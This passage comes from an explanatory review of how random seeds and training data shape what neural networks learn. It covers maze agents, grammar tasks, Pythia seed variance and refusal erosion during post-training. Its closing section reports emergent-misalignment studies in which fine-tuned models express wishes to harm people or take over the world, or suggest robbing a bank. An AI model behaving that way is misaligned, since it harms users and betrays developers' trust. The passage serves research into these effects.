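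McCoy and colleagues think that training has many possible end points and that the network has no built-in tendency towards any one of them, so the starting weights and data order determine which one it reaches. As remedies, they suggest networks with stronger built-in tendencies and training sets that cover more kinds of sentence.

An artificial task produced an even wider range a year earlier. In *The Fine Line between Linguistic Generalization and Failure in Seq2Seq-Attention Models*, Weber, Shekhar and Balasubramanian (2018) trained 50 small networks to replace each symbol in a string with symbols from that symbol's own list. The training strings had 5 to 10 symbols and no repeats. On new strings of this kind, every network scored above 99.7%. On strings of 11 to 15 symbols, accuracy ranged from 0.15% to 97.6%.

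Runs that did well on long strings tended to do badly on strings with repeated symbols, with a correlation of −0.71 between the two scores across all 50 runs. The run that got 97.6% of the long strings right got only 45.7% of the strings with repeated symbols right, while the run that got 0.15% of the long strings right got 98.55% of the strings with repeated symbols right. The runs varied this much even though Weber and colleagues had chosen the learning rate and dropout to do well on unusual strings, averaged over several seeds.

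### Agents that go to different objects

An agent, a program that acts in some environment, can be competent and still pursue a goal its developer didn't intend, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. In a well-known 2022 example, Di Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then put them in mazes with a red line and a yellow gem. The agents reliably went to the gem, as if they had learned to seek the colour and ignore the shape.

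Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, repeated this in smaller mazes, which cut a training run from about 40 hours of GPU time to 40 minutes. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the seed, which set the starting weights and the training mazes. They then tested each agent in the same 1,000 new mazes and took two measurements:

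- Capability was the average number of steps the agent needed to reach an object. A trained agent takes about 4 and one that moves at random takes about 96.
- Preference was the share of mazes in which the agent reached a given object first. A full preference shows up as about 80%, because an agent on its way to one object steps on the other by accident about a fifth of the time.

Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the gem, and several had no preference. When the line was green instead of red, many of the same agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem, and most agents stayed fully capable. Two agents trained identically except for the seed could therefore find their way equally fast but go to different objects.

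The researchers attribute this apparent split between colour and shape mostly to the way computers store pictures. A picture consists of separate red, green and blue values, and pure yellow is red plus green with no blue. An agent can therefore find a yellow line from the red values alone or from the green values alone. An agent that uses only the red values has difficulty detecting a green line, so it goes to the gem. The explanation is less complete for agents that use the green values, because they can detect both objects. Perhaps they choose between them by shape.

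The researchers then replaced the textured backgrounds with black ones and trained 100 new agents. When these agents had to choose between a red line and a green line, roughly equal numbers preferred each, and many had no strong preference. An agent's preference between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in its preference between the yellow gem and the red line. This supports the explanation but leaves much of the variation unaccounted for. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape.

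The data affected the odds here too. Red and green lines produced quite different results on textured backgrounds, probably because the textures contain unequal amounts of each colour. Most of this difference disappeared on black backgrounds, but the seed still determined which colour values each agent used.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also looked for rare behaviour. They trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three sets of colour values, and tested each agent with 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. The researchers checked 22 measurements per agent for anything unusual, so they were likely to find some agents that were unique in some way. But if one seed in 512 produces a particular behaviour, a developer who trained 50 agents would have about a 9% chance of seeing it.

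### Two grammar rules that fit the same questions

The maze agents unintentionally had several equally good ways to find the line. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) used a task deliberately set up so that two rules worked equally well, and varied the rest of the training data to see what would lead models to favour one rule over the other.

In the main task, a small language model must turn a statement into a question. Given "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", it should produce "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" Two rules give this answer. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb (a helping verb such as "does") to the front. The hierarchical rule, which is correct in English, moves the auxiliary of the main clause. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", however, the linear rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?",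 while the hierarchical rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

The two rules give the same answer for every training sentence and different answers for every sentence in the unfamiliar test. A model that has learned either rule therefore gets 100% on familiar questions. On the unfamiliar test, a model that has learned the hierarchical rule gets 100%, and one that has learned the linear rule gets 0%.

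The rest of the training data consists of statements that the model only has to copy. Some are centre-embedded, meaning they have a clause in the middle, like "who doesn't sing" above. To predict their words well, a model has to track which verb belongs to which noun across that clause, which is easier if it represents the structure of the sentence. Others are right-branching, meaning the extra clause comes at the end, and for these a model can usually rely on the nearest noun. In the terms of the feature race, the copied statements change how available each rule is, while both rules remain perfectly predictive on the training questions.

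Qin's team trained small transformers from scratch with 50 seeds for each training set. Without any centre-embedded statements, none of the 50 runs learned the hierarchical rule, whereas runs with only centre-embedded statements strongly favoured it. The team then made five mixtures, each with 50,000 questions and 50,000 statements to copy.

In many runs, accuracy on the unfamiliar questions swung up and down throughout training, even though the loss and the accuracy on familiar questions were steady. To measure these swings, the researchers saved a checkpoint every 2,000 steps and computed the total variation, the average size of the change in accuracy from one checkpoint to the next:

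total variation = (1/T) · Σ |accₜ − accₜ₋₁|

Here accₜ is the accuracy at checkpoint t and T is the number of checkpoints, which is 150 for a run of 300,000 steps. A run that climbs once from 0% to 100% and stays there has a total variation of 100/150, or about 0.7 points. One that keeps jumping between 20% and 80% has a total variation of about 60 points.

In all five mixtures, the stable runs ended at either 100% or 0%. When one kind of statement made up nearly all the copied text, most runs settled on the rule that kind favours. When the kinds were more evenly mixed, more runs were unstable, and the stable ones could settle on either rule. With 10% right-branching statements, for example, some stable runs ended near 100% and others near 0%. Adding just 1% of right-branching statements to centre-embedded ones clearly reduced the chance that a run would learn the hierarchical rule.

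The mixture of training data sets the odds that a run learns the hierarchical rule, learns the linear rule, or settles on no rule. The seed then determines which of these happens in a particular run. A developer can change the odds by changing the mixture, but not by changing the seed. An extreme mixture can come close to fixing the outcome.

An unstable run's result also depends on when training stops. Two checkpoints from the same run can respond differently to a large share of the unfamiliar questions, so a gap between two unstable runs is weak evidence of a lasting difference between them. Qin and colleagues point out that the two groups are clear only when the unstable runs are excluded.

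Training can be stable even when a model hasn't learned a general rule. In another test, all the copied statements were centre-embedded, but the researchers varied the number of sentence structures among them. With fewer than five structures, training was stable but the models had mostly memorised. With only one, a model applied the hierarchical rule to sentences similar to those it had copied but did no better than chance on very different ones. Training was unstable with 5 to 20 structures, and with 50 or more, runs reliably settled on the hierarchical rule.

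On the original dataset for this task, every run scored 0% on the unfamiliar questions once its training loss had levelled off, so every run began with the linear rule. Many later moved away from it, which is evidence against a simple version of path dependence in which a network keeps whatever it learns first. A developer who had checked the rule when the loss levelled off would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the runs that later changed.

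### Same or different?

Data and chance also combine to affect how larger image models behave on unfamiliar inputs. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) took networks that had already learned to match photographs with captions, fine-tuned them to judge whether two objects in a picture are identical, then tested them on other kinds of object.

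The choice of training pictures had a large effect. After fine-tuning on black squiggles, a vision transformer with 86 million weights averaged 97.8% on the three other kinds of object. It averaged 72.6% after fine-tuning on photographs of real things and 68.5% after fine-tuning on coloured, textured shapes. Guessing would give 50%. These figures come from the median of five seeds, so they don't show how much the runs differed. Four of the five squiggle-trained runs got nearly 100% on all the unfamiliar sets, and one did much worse on all of them. Of five ResNet-50 runs fine-tuned on handwritten characters, three scored above 80% and two did much worse. According to the researchers, the seeds differed only in how examples were grouped into batches.

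There are too few runs to tell how common the failures are. One failure in five is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from below 1% to about 70%. The two set-ups with a clear gap on every unfamiliar set were also the two that generalised best. With training pictures that favoured comparing colours or textures, the median run was no better than guessing on squiggles, so a lucky order of examples would have had to make a much bigger difference for a run to do well.

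### How two groups can make progress look sudden

Language models generally improve smoothly as they get larger, but on some tasks the score stays low over a range of sizes and then jumps. Researchers call these jumps emergent capabilities. Some think a model must reach a certain size before it can learn the task. Others think the jump comes from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for nearly right answers. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, propose a third explanation, that at each size some training runs learn the task and others don't, and the share that do rises gradually with size.

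Suppose every run scores either 5% or 95%, and larger models are more likely to succeed.

| Model size | Share of runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 14% | 5% |
| Medium | 30% | 32% | 5% |
| Large | 60% | 59% | 95% |
| Very large | 90% | 86% | 95% |

The average score rises steadily with model size, passing through 32% and 59%, although no single run scores near either figure. The most common score jumps from 5% to 95% between medium and large, although the chance of success only doubles. A developer who trains one model at each size has a 71% chance of seeing the score start low, jump once and stay high, and the jump could come at any of the three steps. The developer also has a 25% chance of seeing the score fall at least once as the models get larger.

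Zhao's team found this pattern in small transformers that learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. They trained each model size with 200 seeds, and at many sizes the scores split into a high group and a low group. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the share of successful runs and their average score mostly rose gradually. A series of runs at increasing sizes looked smooth if it stayed in one group, but looked like a breakthrough if it switched.

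In a related counting task, one-layer networks of every width failed on long sequences, although they scored almost perfectly at familiar lengths. In the addition task, the group of successful runs appeared abruptly once the network had three layers. Model size therefore determines whether a network can succeed and, if it can, how likely it is to do so. This partly supports the idea that capabilities need a minimum size, but that minimum can be well below the size at which most runs succeed.

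The addition models still fell into two groups when the researchers scored them by their loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer. This loss changes smoothly as a model improves, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't fully explain the two groups.

They looked for the same effect in Qwen2.5, a family of language models, using MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Repeating the whole pretraining would have taken too much compute, so they reset the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then continued training on news text mixed with varying proportions of MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture, using the half-billion-weight version. With 5% MMLU questions, most runs scored near 0%. With 10%, some runs stayed near 0% and others reached at least 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. With more than 20%, all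 80 runs scored around 25% or higher.

This experiment is weaker evidence about emergence in real pretraining, because the runs differed in how well they recovered from damage to one model. A run that scored near 0% hadn't relearned to answer with one of the four options, but it may have kept much of its knowledge. Still, the experiment shows that a language model's general training loss can have a smooth, single-peaked distribution across seeds while its scores on one task fall into separate groups.

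### From small models to larger ones

Making a model larger can remove these splits or create them. With 10% MMLU questions, the version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights succeeded consistently where the smaller version had split. Zhao and colleagues found the opposite in the grammar task. When 90% of the copied statements favoured the hierarchical rule, three-layer networks clustered around 70% on the unfamiliar questions, while most six-layer networks reached 100% and some fell to 0%. Probably only the larger networks could fully learn either rule.

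Pretraining on more data doesn't always remove the variation between runs. D'Amour and colleagues repeated their image test with 30 fine-tuning runs of a much larger network pretrained on 300 million images. This network was far more accurate on ObjectNet than ResNet-50, at 52.0%, but its accuracy varied about five times as much between runs there as on the standard test. ResNet-50's accuracy varied twice as much.

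The artificial tasks show that a seed can determine which of two general rules a model learns, but not how often this happens in large models. The grammar task has a vocabulary of 72 words, and its training data deliberately exclude any question that would distinguish the two rules. Ordinary text contains evidence that does distinguish them. Qin's team cite work by Mueller and Linzen in which transformers pretrained on Wikipedia or on speech to children learned the hierarchical rule for questions. A large language model would therefore be unlikely to get this rule wrong because of its seed. Seeds are more likely to matter where the training text provides little evidence, as in rare or new situations. The BERT and ImageNet results show that different solutions can fit natural data almost equally well too, though those models are tiny by current standards.

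On this evidence, the seed matters most when the data support two solutions about equally, the network can learn both, and the two give different answers on the new inputs. Where the data clearly favour one solution, nearly all runs learn it, even if it is a shortcut. Testing on more inputs of the same kind can't show which solution a model has learned. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) argues that underspecified problems need additional information about the task. In the maze, this could simply be a few training levels with lines of other colours.

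## Do differences between pretraining runs persist in finished language models?

The grammar and addition experiments used small networks and artificial tasks. The model behind a chatbot goes through much longer pretraining on ordinary text, and then through post-training. Chance differences between pretraining runs affect the chatbot's users only if they persist through both stages. Long pretraining might remove them because every run fits the same text, and post-training might do so because it pushes every model towards the same kind of answer.

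### Fifty runs of one recipe

*PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) repeated the pretraining of Pythia, a public family of language models, with new seeds. Together with the existing models, this gave ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Every run had 143,000 steps of about two million tokens, or 300 billion tokens in all, from a public collection of English documents called the Pile. The seed determined the starting weights and the order of the documents. The software joins the shuffled documents and cuts them into sequences of equal length, so different seeds also produced different sequences.

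The runs were very similar on average measures. Larger models did better than smaller ones whatever the seed, and at each size nearly all runs reached similar accuracy. They also learned at a similar pace, with accuracy starting to rise after about 1,000 steps. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the models' inner layers to detect seven kinds of linguistic information, such as parts of speech and the topic of a text. In most cases this information was close to its final level by step 10,000.

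The models' individual answers were less alike. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. From about step 10,000 to the end of training, κ between seeds stayed at about 0.5. On a test with four equally popular options, chance agreement is 25%, so a κ of 0.5 means that two models choose the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. At step 1,000, when the models had barely begun to answer sensibly, κ was about 0.7, and it fell as they became more accurate. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the early agreement was high because the models all started with the same wrong default answer.

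Models this small lack the knowledge to answer many of the questions. When a model scores two options about equally, a slight difference in its weights can decide which one it picks, so larger models might give the same answers more often simply because they have more knowledge. Scores on tests of gender bias also varied a lot between seeds. The researchers conjecture that this is because the tests are short or poorly made.

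### Two runs that went wrong

Two of the ten runs at the largest size were clear outliers. Van der Wal and colleagues compared runs on four tests where every model did better than guessing, and only these two were more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. They were also the only runs with loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss.

A third method used only the weights. It summarised each checkpoint with 14 numbers, such as the average size of the weights and how widely they were spread. A statistical model then used these numbers to sort the checkpoints into five states. Ordinary runs passed through the states in a fixed order. The two bad runs entered the third state too early, skipped the fourth, and later fell back to the first as their accuracy collapsed.

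The weights of the bad runs therefore became abnormal long before their test scores fell. However, the method is of limited use as an early warning because it predicted final accuracy reliably only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps. Over the whole run, the time spent in each state explained 99% of the variation in final accuracy among models with 410 million weights, but only 3% among those with 160 million, where no run had failed. The method seems good at distinguishing failed runs from healthy ones but much worse at ranking healthy runs.

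Two failures in ten runs are compatible with a true failure rate of about 3% to 56%. A developer would probably notice a loss spike and restart the run, so the runs that look healthy matter more here.

Deliberate changes to the order of the text also left the broad course of training intact. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining: An Analysis of Learning Dynamics*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained Pythia models on the same samples of text in random order and in three sorted orders, such as from rare words to common ones. The models went through the same sequence of states in every order, but the time they spent in each state changed. In small models, however, sorting samples by the variety of their verbs raised accuracy, and reversing that order removed much of the gain. The differences in training stability between the orders were smaller in larger models.

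### Repeated runs of larger models

Only a few researchers have repeated pretraining with more than a billion weights, and their results conflict. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares three seeds of a model with three billion weights, which had average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 across a range of tests. A first stage of training on an artificial language raised the average by 1.7 to 1.9 points with every seed. On BLiMP, which tests whether a model rates grammatical sentences as more likely than ungrammatical ones, the runs without this stage differed by up to 1.6 points, and adding it changed the score by −0.3 to +0.9 points. A researcher who trained only one pair of models, one with the extra stage and one without, could therefore have concluded that it helps with grammar or that it does harm, depending on the seed.

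*Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports much less stable results for models with 1.3 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens of text. Accuracy on several benchmarks varied widely across eight seeds, and still varied substantially when the text order was fixed and only the starting weights changed. Accuracy was relatively stable on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most likely continuation of a passage. Some of the variation may be the test-set noise that Jordan described, so the spread alone doesn't show that some runs produced better models.

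### How runs drift apart and come together again

A test score uses only a model's chosen answer. Researchers can compare two runs in much more detail by looking at the probabilities they give to every possible next token. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, did this for five of the ten PolyPythias seeds at each size. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two models p and q in a given context is

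KL(p, q) = Σ p(s) · log [ p(s) / q(s) ]

where the sum runs over every possible next token s. The divergence is zero if the models give identical probabilities, and it grows as their predictions differ. The expected per-token divergence is the average over many contexts and over pairs of seeds. The researchers computed it on 4,662 tokens of text that the models hadn't trained on.

Two models can both improve while becoming less alike. Suppose there are only two contexts, one always followed by the word A and the other always by B. Two models start by giving each word a 50% probability in both contexts. The divergence between them is zero, and each has a loss of 0.69. One model then learns the first context and gives A 90% there, while the other learns the second context and gives B 90%. Each model's loss falls to 0.40, but the divergence between them rises to 0.44. Once each has learned the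 other context equally well, the loss is 0.11 and the divergence is back to zero.

The Pythia models went through something similar, in four phases:

| Steps | What the models predict | Models with different seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | All tokens are about equally likely | Alike, with little change |
| 16 to 256 | Common tokens are likelier, whatever the context | Quickly become more alike |
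| 256 to 2,000 | Predictions begin to depend on the context | Quickly become less alike |
| 2,000 to the end | Predictions use more of the context | Slowly become more alike again, except in the smallest models |

The models' loss on the held-back text fell throughout, so it couldn't be used to detect that they were moving apart in the third phase. This phase ends less than 2% of the way through training, much as the image classifiers of Kwok and colleagues were sensitive for a brief period early on. The two results aren't directly comparable, because nobody nudged the Pythia models at different steps. The learning rate was also still rising for most of the first three phases, which Fehlauer and colleagues warn may have affected the pattern.

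The last phase begins around the time that pattern-repeating circuits called induction heads form, and Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that these may help stabilise training. Larger models then become alike faster, while the smallest end about as far apart as they began. A likely reason is that all the models are learning to match the same text. Any two models that matched its probabilities perfectly would make identical predictions, and larger models come closer to doing so. A small model has to leave something out, and models trained from different seeds may leave out different things. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

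Even the larger models became alike only on some words. Their predictions became similar for frequent words and for function words such as "the" and "of". They differed more on nouns and adjectives, and somewhat less on verbs. On rare words, the models ended up further apart than they were before training. Untrained models are close together because they all give nearly equal probabilities to every word. Word frequency and word type each had an effect after the researchers controlled for the other. This fits the earlier finding that the seed matters most where the training data provide little evidence. The word "the" appears millions of times in the training data, but a rare surname might appear only a few times, which leaves more room for chance.

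In PolyPythias, the models' answers to test questions didn't become more alike during the last phase of training, although the larger models' probabilities did. Two models' probabilities can move closer together while their most probable answers remain different.

### Matched models that react differently to the same training

Post-training gives these differences another chance to disappear, or to grow. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, tested whether two models that behave alike after instruction tuning still behave alike after further training. They started from a single partly trained model with one billion weights, which had seen 49 billion tokens. They made six copies and trained each on another 500 million tokens, about 1% of the text so far, from a different source:

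- ordinary web text
- web text chosen by a different filter
- discussion of values and of how AI models should behave
- safety text, with harmful requests, bad draft answers and criticism of them
- mathematical web text
- artificially written educational text

All six copies then went through the same post-training. Instruction tuning on 100,000 example answers taught the models to refuse harmful requests. Preference training on 60,000 pairs of better and worse answers then rewarded helpfulness and had nothing to do with refusal. The researchers repeated the post-training with three seeds.

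The outcome was how often each model refused requests from three sets of harmful prompts. A program counted an answer as a refusal if it contained one of ten phrases, such as "I cannot", near the start. A separately trained classifier agreed with it on 97% to 99% of answers. A model can end with a high refusal rate because it started high or because it lost little, so Lu and colleagues measured the loss itself:

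erosion = refusal rate after instruction tuning − refusal rate after the next stage

After instruction tuning, the copy trained on safety text refused slightly less often than the copy trained on ordinary web text, at about 88% against 89%. The two were also within about a point of each other on following instructions and on general ability. Preference training made both refuse less, but by different amounts:

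| Set of harmful requests | Erosion, web text | Erosion, safety text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 points | 8.4 points | 3.3 points |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 points | 27.8 points | 5.2 points |
| XSTest, unsafe part | 51.9 points | 35.7 points | 16.2 points |
| Average | 32.2 points | 24.0 points | 8.2 points |

The safety copy therefore ended with a refusal rate of about 64%, compared with about 57% for the web copy, and its rate was higher on all three sets. Two thirds of the average difference comes from XSTest, which has only 200 unsafe prompts, so 8.2 points is a rough estimate of the difference on other requests.

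Reinforcement learning produced the same difference between the two models. When rewarded for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, both learned to do so about 59% of the time, but the web copy's refusal rate fell by 16.9 points and the safety copy's by 6.1. On a second arithmetic task, the rates fell by 18.2 and 10.5 points. Since both models learned the arithmetic equally well, the difference in refusal can't be due to one having learned less.

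### Is it the content, the order or chance?

Lu and colleagues also trained two models on the same safety text and the same filtered web text, in opposite orders. Preference training lowered refusal by an average of about 21 points in the model trained on the safety text last, and by about 36 points in the model trained on it first. This is a direct example of path dependence, because only the order of the data differed.

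The evidence is weaker that safety content in particular is responsible. The filtered web text and the mathematical text gave no protection, and the discussion of values gave little overall. But the copy trained on educational text ended with a refusal rate that the researchers couldn't distinguish from the safety copy's. The educational text protected refusal well on XSTest but only weakly on AdvBench.

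The six copies may also have been less well matched than the pairwise tests suggest. None of the other five differed significantly from the safety copy after instruction tuning, but with three runs per copy, those tests could detect only large differences. A test of all six together divides the variation between copies by the variation between seeds. The ratio was 3.3 after instruction tuning, slightly above the usual significance threshold of 3.1 for six groups of three, and 16.4 after preference training. The copies therefore probably differed a little after instruction tuning and much more after preference training.

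A more serious gap is that the three seeds varied only the post-training. Each copy came from a single training run on its 500 million tokens, so the experiment can't show how much two copies trained on the same source would differ by chance. Several other results suggest that chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect. A new safety copy, which saw each safety text only once instead of 2.3 times, lost about as little refusal as the first. In a Pythia model with one billion weights, the web copy lost 25.3 points and the safety copy lost 10.5. These copies were less well matched, because the safety copy started almost five points lower, but it still ended ten points higher.

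The effect shrank when the final portion of text was a smaller share of all pretraining. When that portion was 1% the size of the earlier text, safety text preserved 9.1 points of refusal, counted slightly differently. When the researchers added the same 500 million tokens to a model that had already seen 504 billion, a share of 0.1%, the text preserved 3.0 points, less than the standard deviation of 4.5. After four trillion tokens, it preserved about 0.5 points. A developer who reserves the last few percent of pretraining for selected text would still be well within the range where the effect appeared.

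Retaining more refusal didn't clearly make the model safer. The safety copy also refused more harmless requests, lost 0.9 points on tests of general ability, and produced at most slightly less harmful text according to a classifier. Nobody has identified why it retained more refusal. Preference training changed the weights of both models by about the same amount, and a search for a difference in the internal direction associated with refusal was inconclusive.

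This experiment deliberately changed the data but kept the same pretraining seed. Chang and colleagues measured the effect of chance in pretraining by comparing refusal patterns across 150 post-trained models with one billion weights. The average correlation was 0.984 between models from the same pretraining run. It fell to 0.844 when they repeated a run from its own seed, so that only hardware and software could differ, to 0.811 with a new pretraining seed, and to 0.779 when the data changed as well.

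### Mild preferences that become strong ones

Post-training can also strengthen a tendency that is barely noticeable in the pretrained model. Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, studied requests for random answers, such as a digit from 0 to 9 or the roll of a die. No answer is better than another, so any preference must come from the model. They used 15 such tasks and two model families, OLMo 2 and Tulu 3, whose developers had published a checkpoint after each training stage. For each task, they tried 100 openings for the model's reply, from "Maybe:" to "According to my calculations, the number is", and collected 2,000 answers with each opening.

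The pretrained models' preferences depended on the opening, so a model might favour 7 with one opening and 1 with another. After instruction tuning, the model gave nearly the same mixture of answers whatever the opening. This mixture closely resembled one that the pretrained model had produced with a particular opening. Preference training and reinforcement learning then made the common answers in the mixture even more common.

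To measure the concentration, Samanta and colleagues took the pretrained mixture that best matched the tuned model and kept the most probable answers that together made up 90% of its probability. They then tracked the average probability that each later model gave those answers across all the openings. By the end of post-training, this share was about 1.43 times its original value in OLMo 2 and 1.28 times in Tulu 3. At 1.43 times, an average share of 60% would rise to about 86%. Probability didn't concentrate like this when the task was to choose a number from 1 to 500, and the researchers think their measures work poorly with so many possible answers.

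The researchers chose the best match out of 100 after seeing what the tuned model did, which accounts for part of the resemblance. The loss of variety between openings doesn't depend on that choice, so it is the stronger finding.

This kind of amplification could turn a tiny difference between pretraining runs into an obvious one. Suppose that one pretrained model answers 7 in 30% of cases and 3 in 25%, while a model from a second run has these figures reversed. In each model, the odds between the two answers are 1.2 to 1, which is hard to notice. If post-training raised these odds to the tenth power, the first model would answer 7 about six times as often as 3, and the second would do the opposite.

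Samanta and colleagues didn't compare repeated pretraining runs, but one of their results suggests that differences between runs wouldn't persist in the models' choice of random numbers. A mixture of answers from the pretrained OLMo 2 also predicted the answers Tulu 3 would end up giving, although Tulu 3 was built on a different pretrained model. The preference therefore probably comes from habits in human writing that both models learned. Strengthening a preference makes the finished models more alike if all runs share it, but would drive them apart if it arose by chance. Nobody can tell from a single run whether a preference is shared or arose by chance.

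### Similar averages, different answers

As with Jordan's image classifiers, language models trained with the same recipe get similar average scores but disagree on individual items. If one run scores 54% on a broad set of tests, another healthy run will probably score about the same. But the specific questions the first run gets wrong, or the requests it fails to refuse, are much weaker evidence of what the second will do.

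Measurement noise doesn't explain all the disagreement. Refusal patterns from the same pretraining run match almost perfectly, which shows that each run produces stable tendencies that a new round of the same post-training doesn't erase. The results of Lu and colleagues also show that models with closely matching average behaviour won't necessarily respond alike to the next stage of training.

All these models are small by current standards. PolyPythias stops at 410 million weights, and the experiments on refusal used one billion. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) covers the largest models trained repeatedly here, ten models with seven billion weights, each trained on 210 billion tokens and differing only in their starting weights. It is uncertain how results from the smaller models apply to larger ones. Larger Pythia models became alike faster, but the only two failed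 runs were at the largest size.

The main obstacle to better evidence is the amount of computation required. Elgaar and Amiri needed about 530 hours on one A100 GPU for a model with 70 million weights, and 2,730 hours for one with 410 million. According to Chang and colleagues, each of the ten runs with seven billion weights took about 15,000 hours, or 150,000 for the whole set. Computation grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of tokens, so a single run with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens would take about 11 million A100-hours, and ten seeds would take ten times as many.

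Researchers can avoid most of the compute needed to repeat pretraining by copying a partly trained model and varying only the last portion of text, as Lu and colleagues did, though this can't reveal differences that arise at the start of pretraining. Fine-tuning on a small, narrow dataset takes even less compute, so researchers can repeat it with many seeds.

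## Does a small fine-tuning set change behaviour broadly, and how reliably?

Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples can change a language model's behaviour on subjects far from those in the examples. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of flawed answers starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. A misaligned model acts against what developers and users want, for instance by recommending crimes or expressing a wish to control people.

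Researchers have claimed that a small fine-tuning set has a large effect on behaviour, that the effect varies between runs, and that it was hard to predict. Each claim needs separate evidence, because a large effect could be consistent across runs, or predictable once somebody knew what to measure.

### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

Betley and colleagues first reported the effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a later version of which appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programs, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. Afterwards, the model's answers to questions unrelated to code expressed a willingness to harm people and a wish to take over the world. A copy fine-tuned on secure code did not give such answers.

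The size of the effect depends on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions and 6% on 48. The 6% figure is fairer because the original researchers fixed the 48 questions in advance, whereas they picked the eight afterwards because those questions showed interesting behaviour.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o. On the same eight questions, 7.5% of the answers were misaligned after training on insecure code and 0.2% after training on secure code. When asked for its wish, the insecure-code model averaged 66 out of 100 for alignment, compared with 98 for the secure-code model. When a user complained about her husband, the scores were 91 and 94. Although the insecure-code model sometimes gave harmful answers to questions that didn't ask for harm, it still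 refused 98.1% of openly harmful requests, compared with 99.0% for the secure-code model.

### Bad advice has a stronger effect than bad code

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) extended the experiment to eight other subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each subject, 6,000 questions were generated, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Training GPT-4o on any set of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, more so than training it on insecure code did. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on the correct answers did not cause broad misalignment. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones.

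Fine-tuning can cause misalignment even when only some of the data is bad. In sets of 6,000 examples, mild misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health answers were subtly wrong, but for code it appeared only when three quarters of the examples were bad.

The effect also appears in much smaller models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 27 billion weights on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security. Another language model then scored the fine-tuned models' answers to the eight original questions. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Between 17% and 35% of answers were misaligned, compared with at most 0.42% after training on good answers in the same subjects.

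Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning. They rewarded o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, whenever a grader judged its answer inaccurate. The reward did not depend on politics or violence, yet the resulting models also became misaligned on unrelated questions. They infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

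### A character may be easier to strengthen than a rule

One explanation for broad changes in behaviour starts with pretraining. The training text contains many kinds of character, which researchers call personas, and the model learns to imitate them. Some are malicious or sarcastic. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice strengthens a malicious persona, because that persona would give such advice. It would also do many other harmful things, so these become more likely too.

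A simplified calculation shows why training on bad medical advice can favour a broadly malicious adviser over a narrow rule. Suppose a model's answers come from a mixture of three sources: a helpful adviser with a weight of 99%, a malicious adviser with 1%, and the rule "give bad advice about medicine only" with one in a million. Suppose a bad medical answer is 50 times as likely to come from the malicious adviser or the rule as from the helpful adviser. Three such answers multiply the odds of each relative to the helpful adviser by 50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000, which gives the malicious adviser 99.9% of the weight. Because the narrow rule fits the data only as well as the malicious adviser does, the malicious adviser remains 10,000 times as probable as the rule.

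Only examples from outside medicine can separate the two. Suppose the malicious adviser is 50 times less likely than the narrow rule to produce a good answer on another subject. Then, after six bad medical answers and three good answers elsewhere, the narrow rule is 12.5 times as probable as the malicious adviser. Gradient descent doesn't literally update probabilities like this, but the example shows how two solutions can predict the data equally well while one is much easier to reach because pretraining has already built it.

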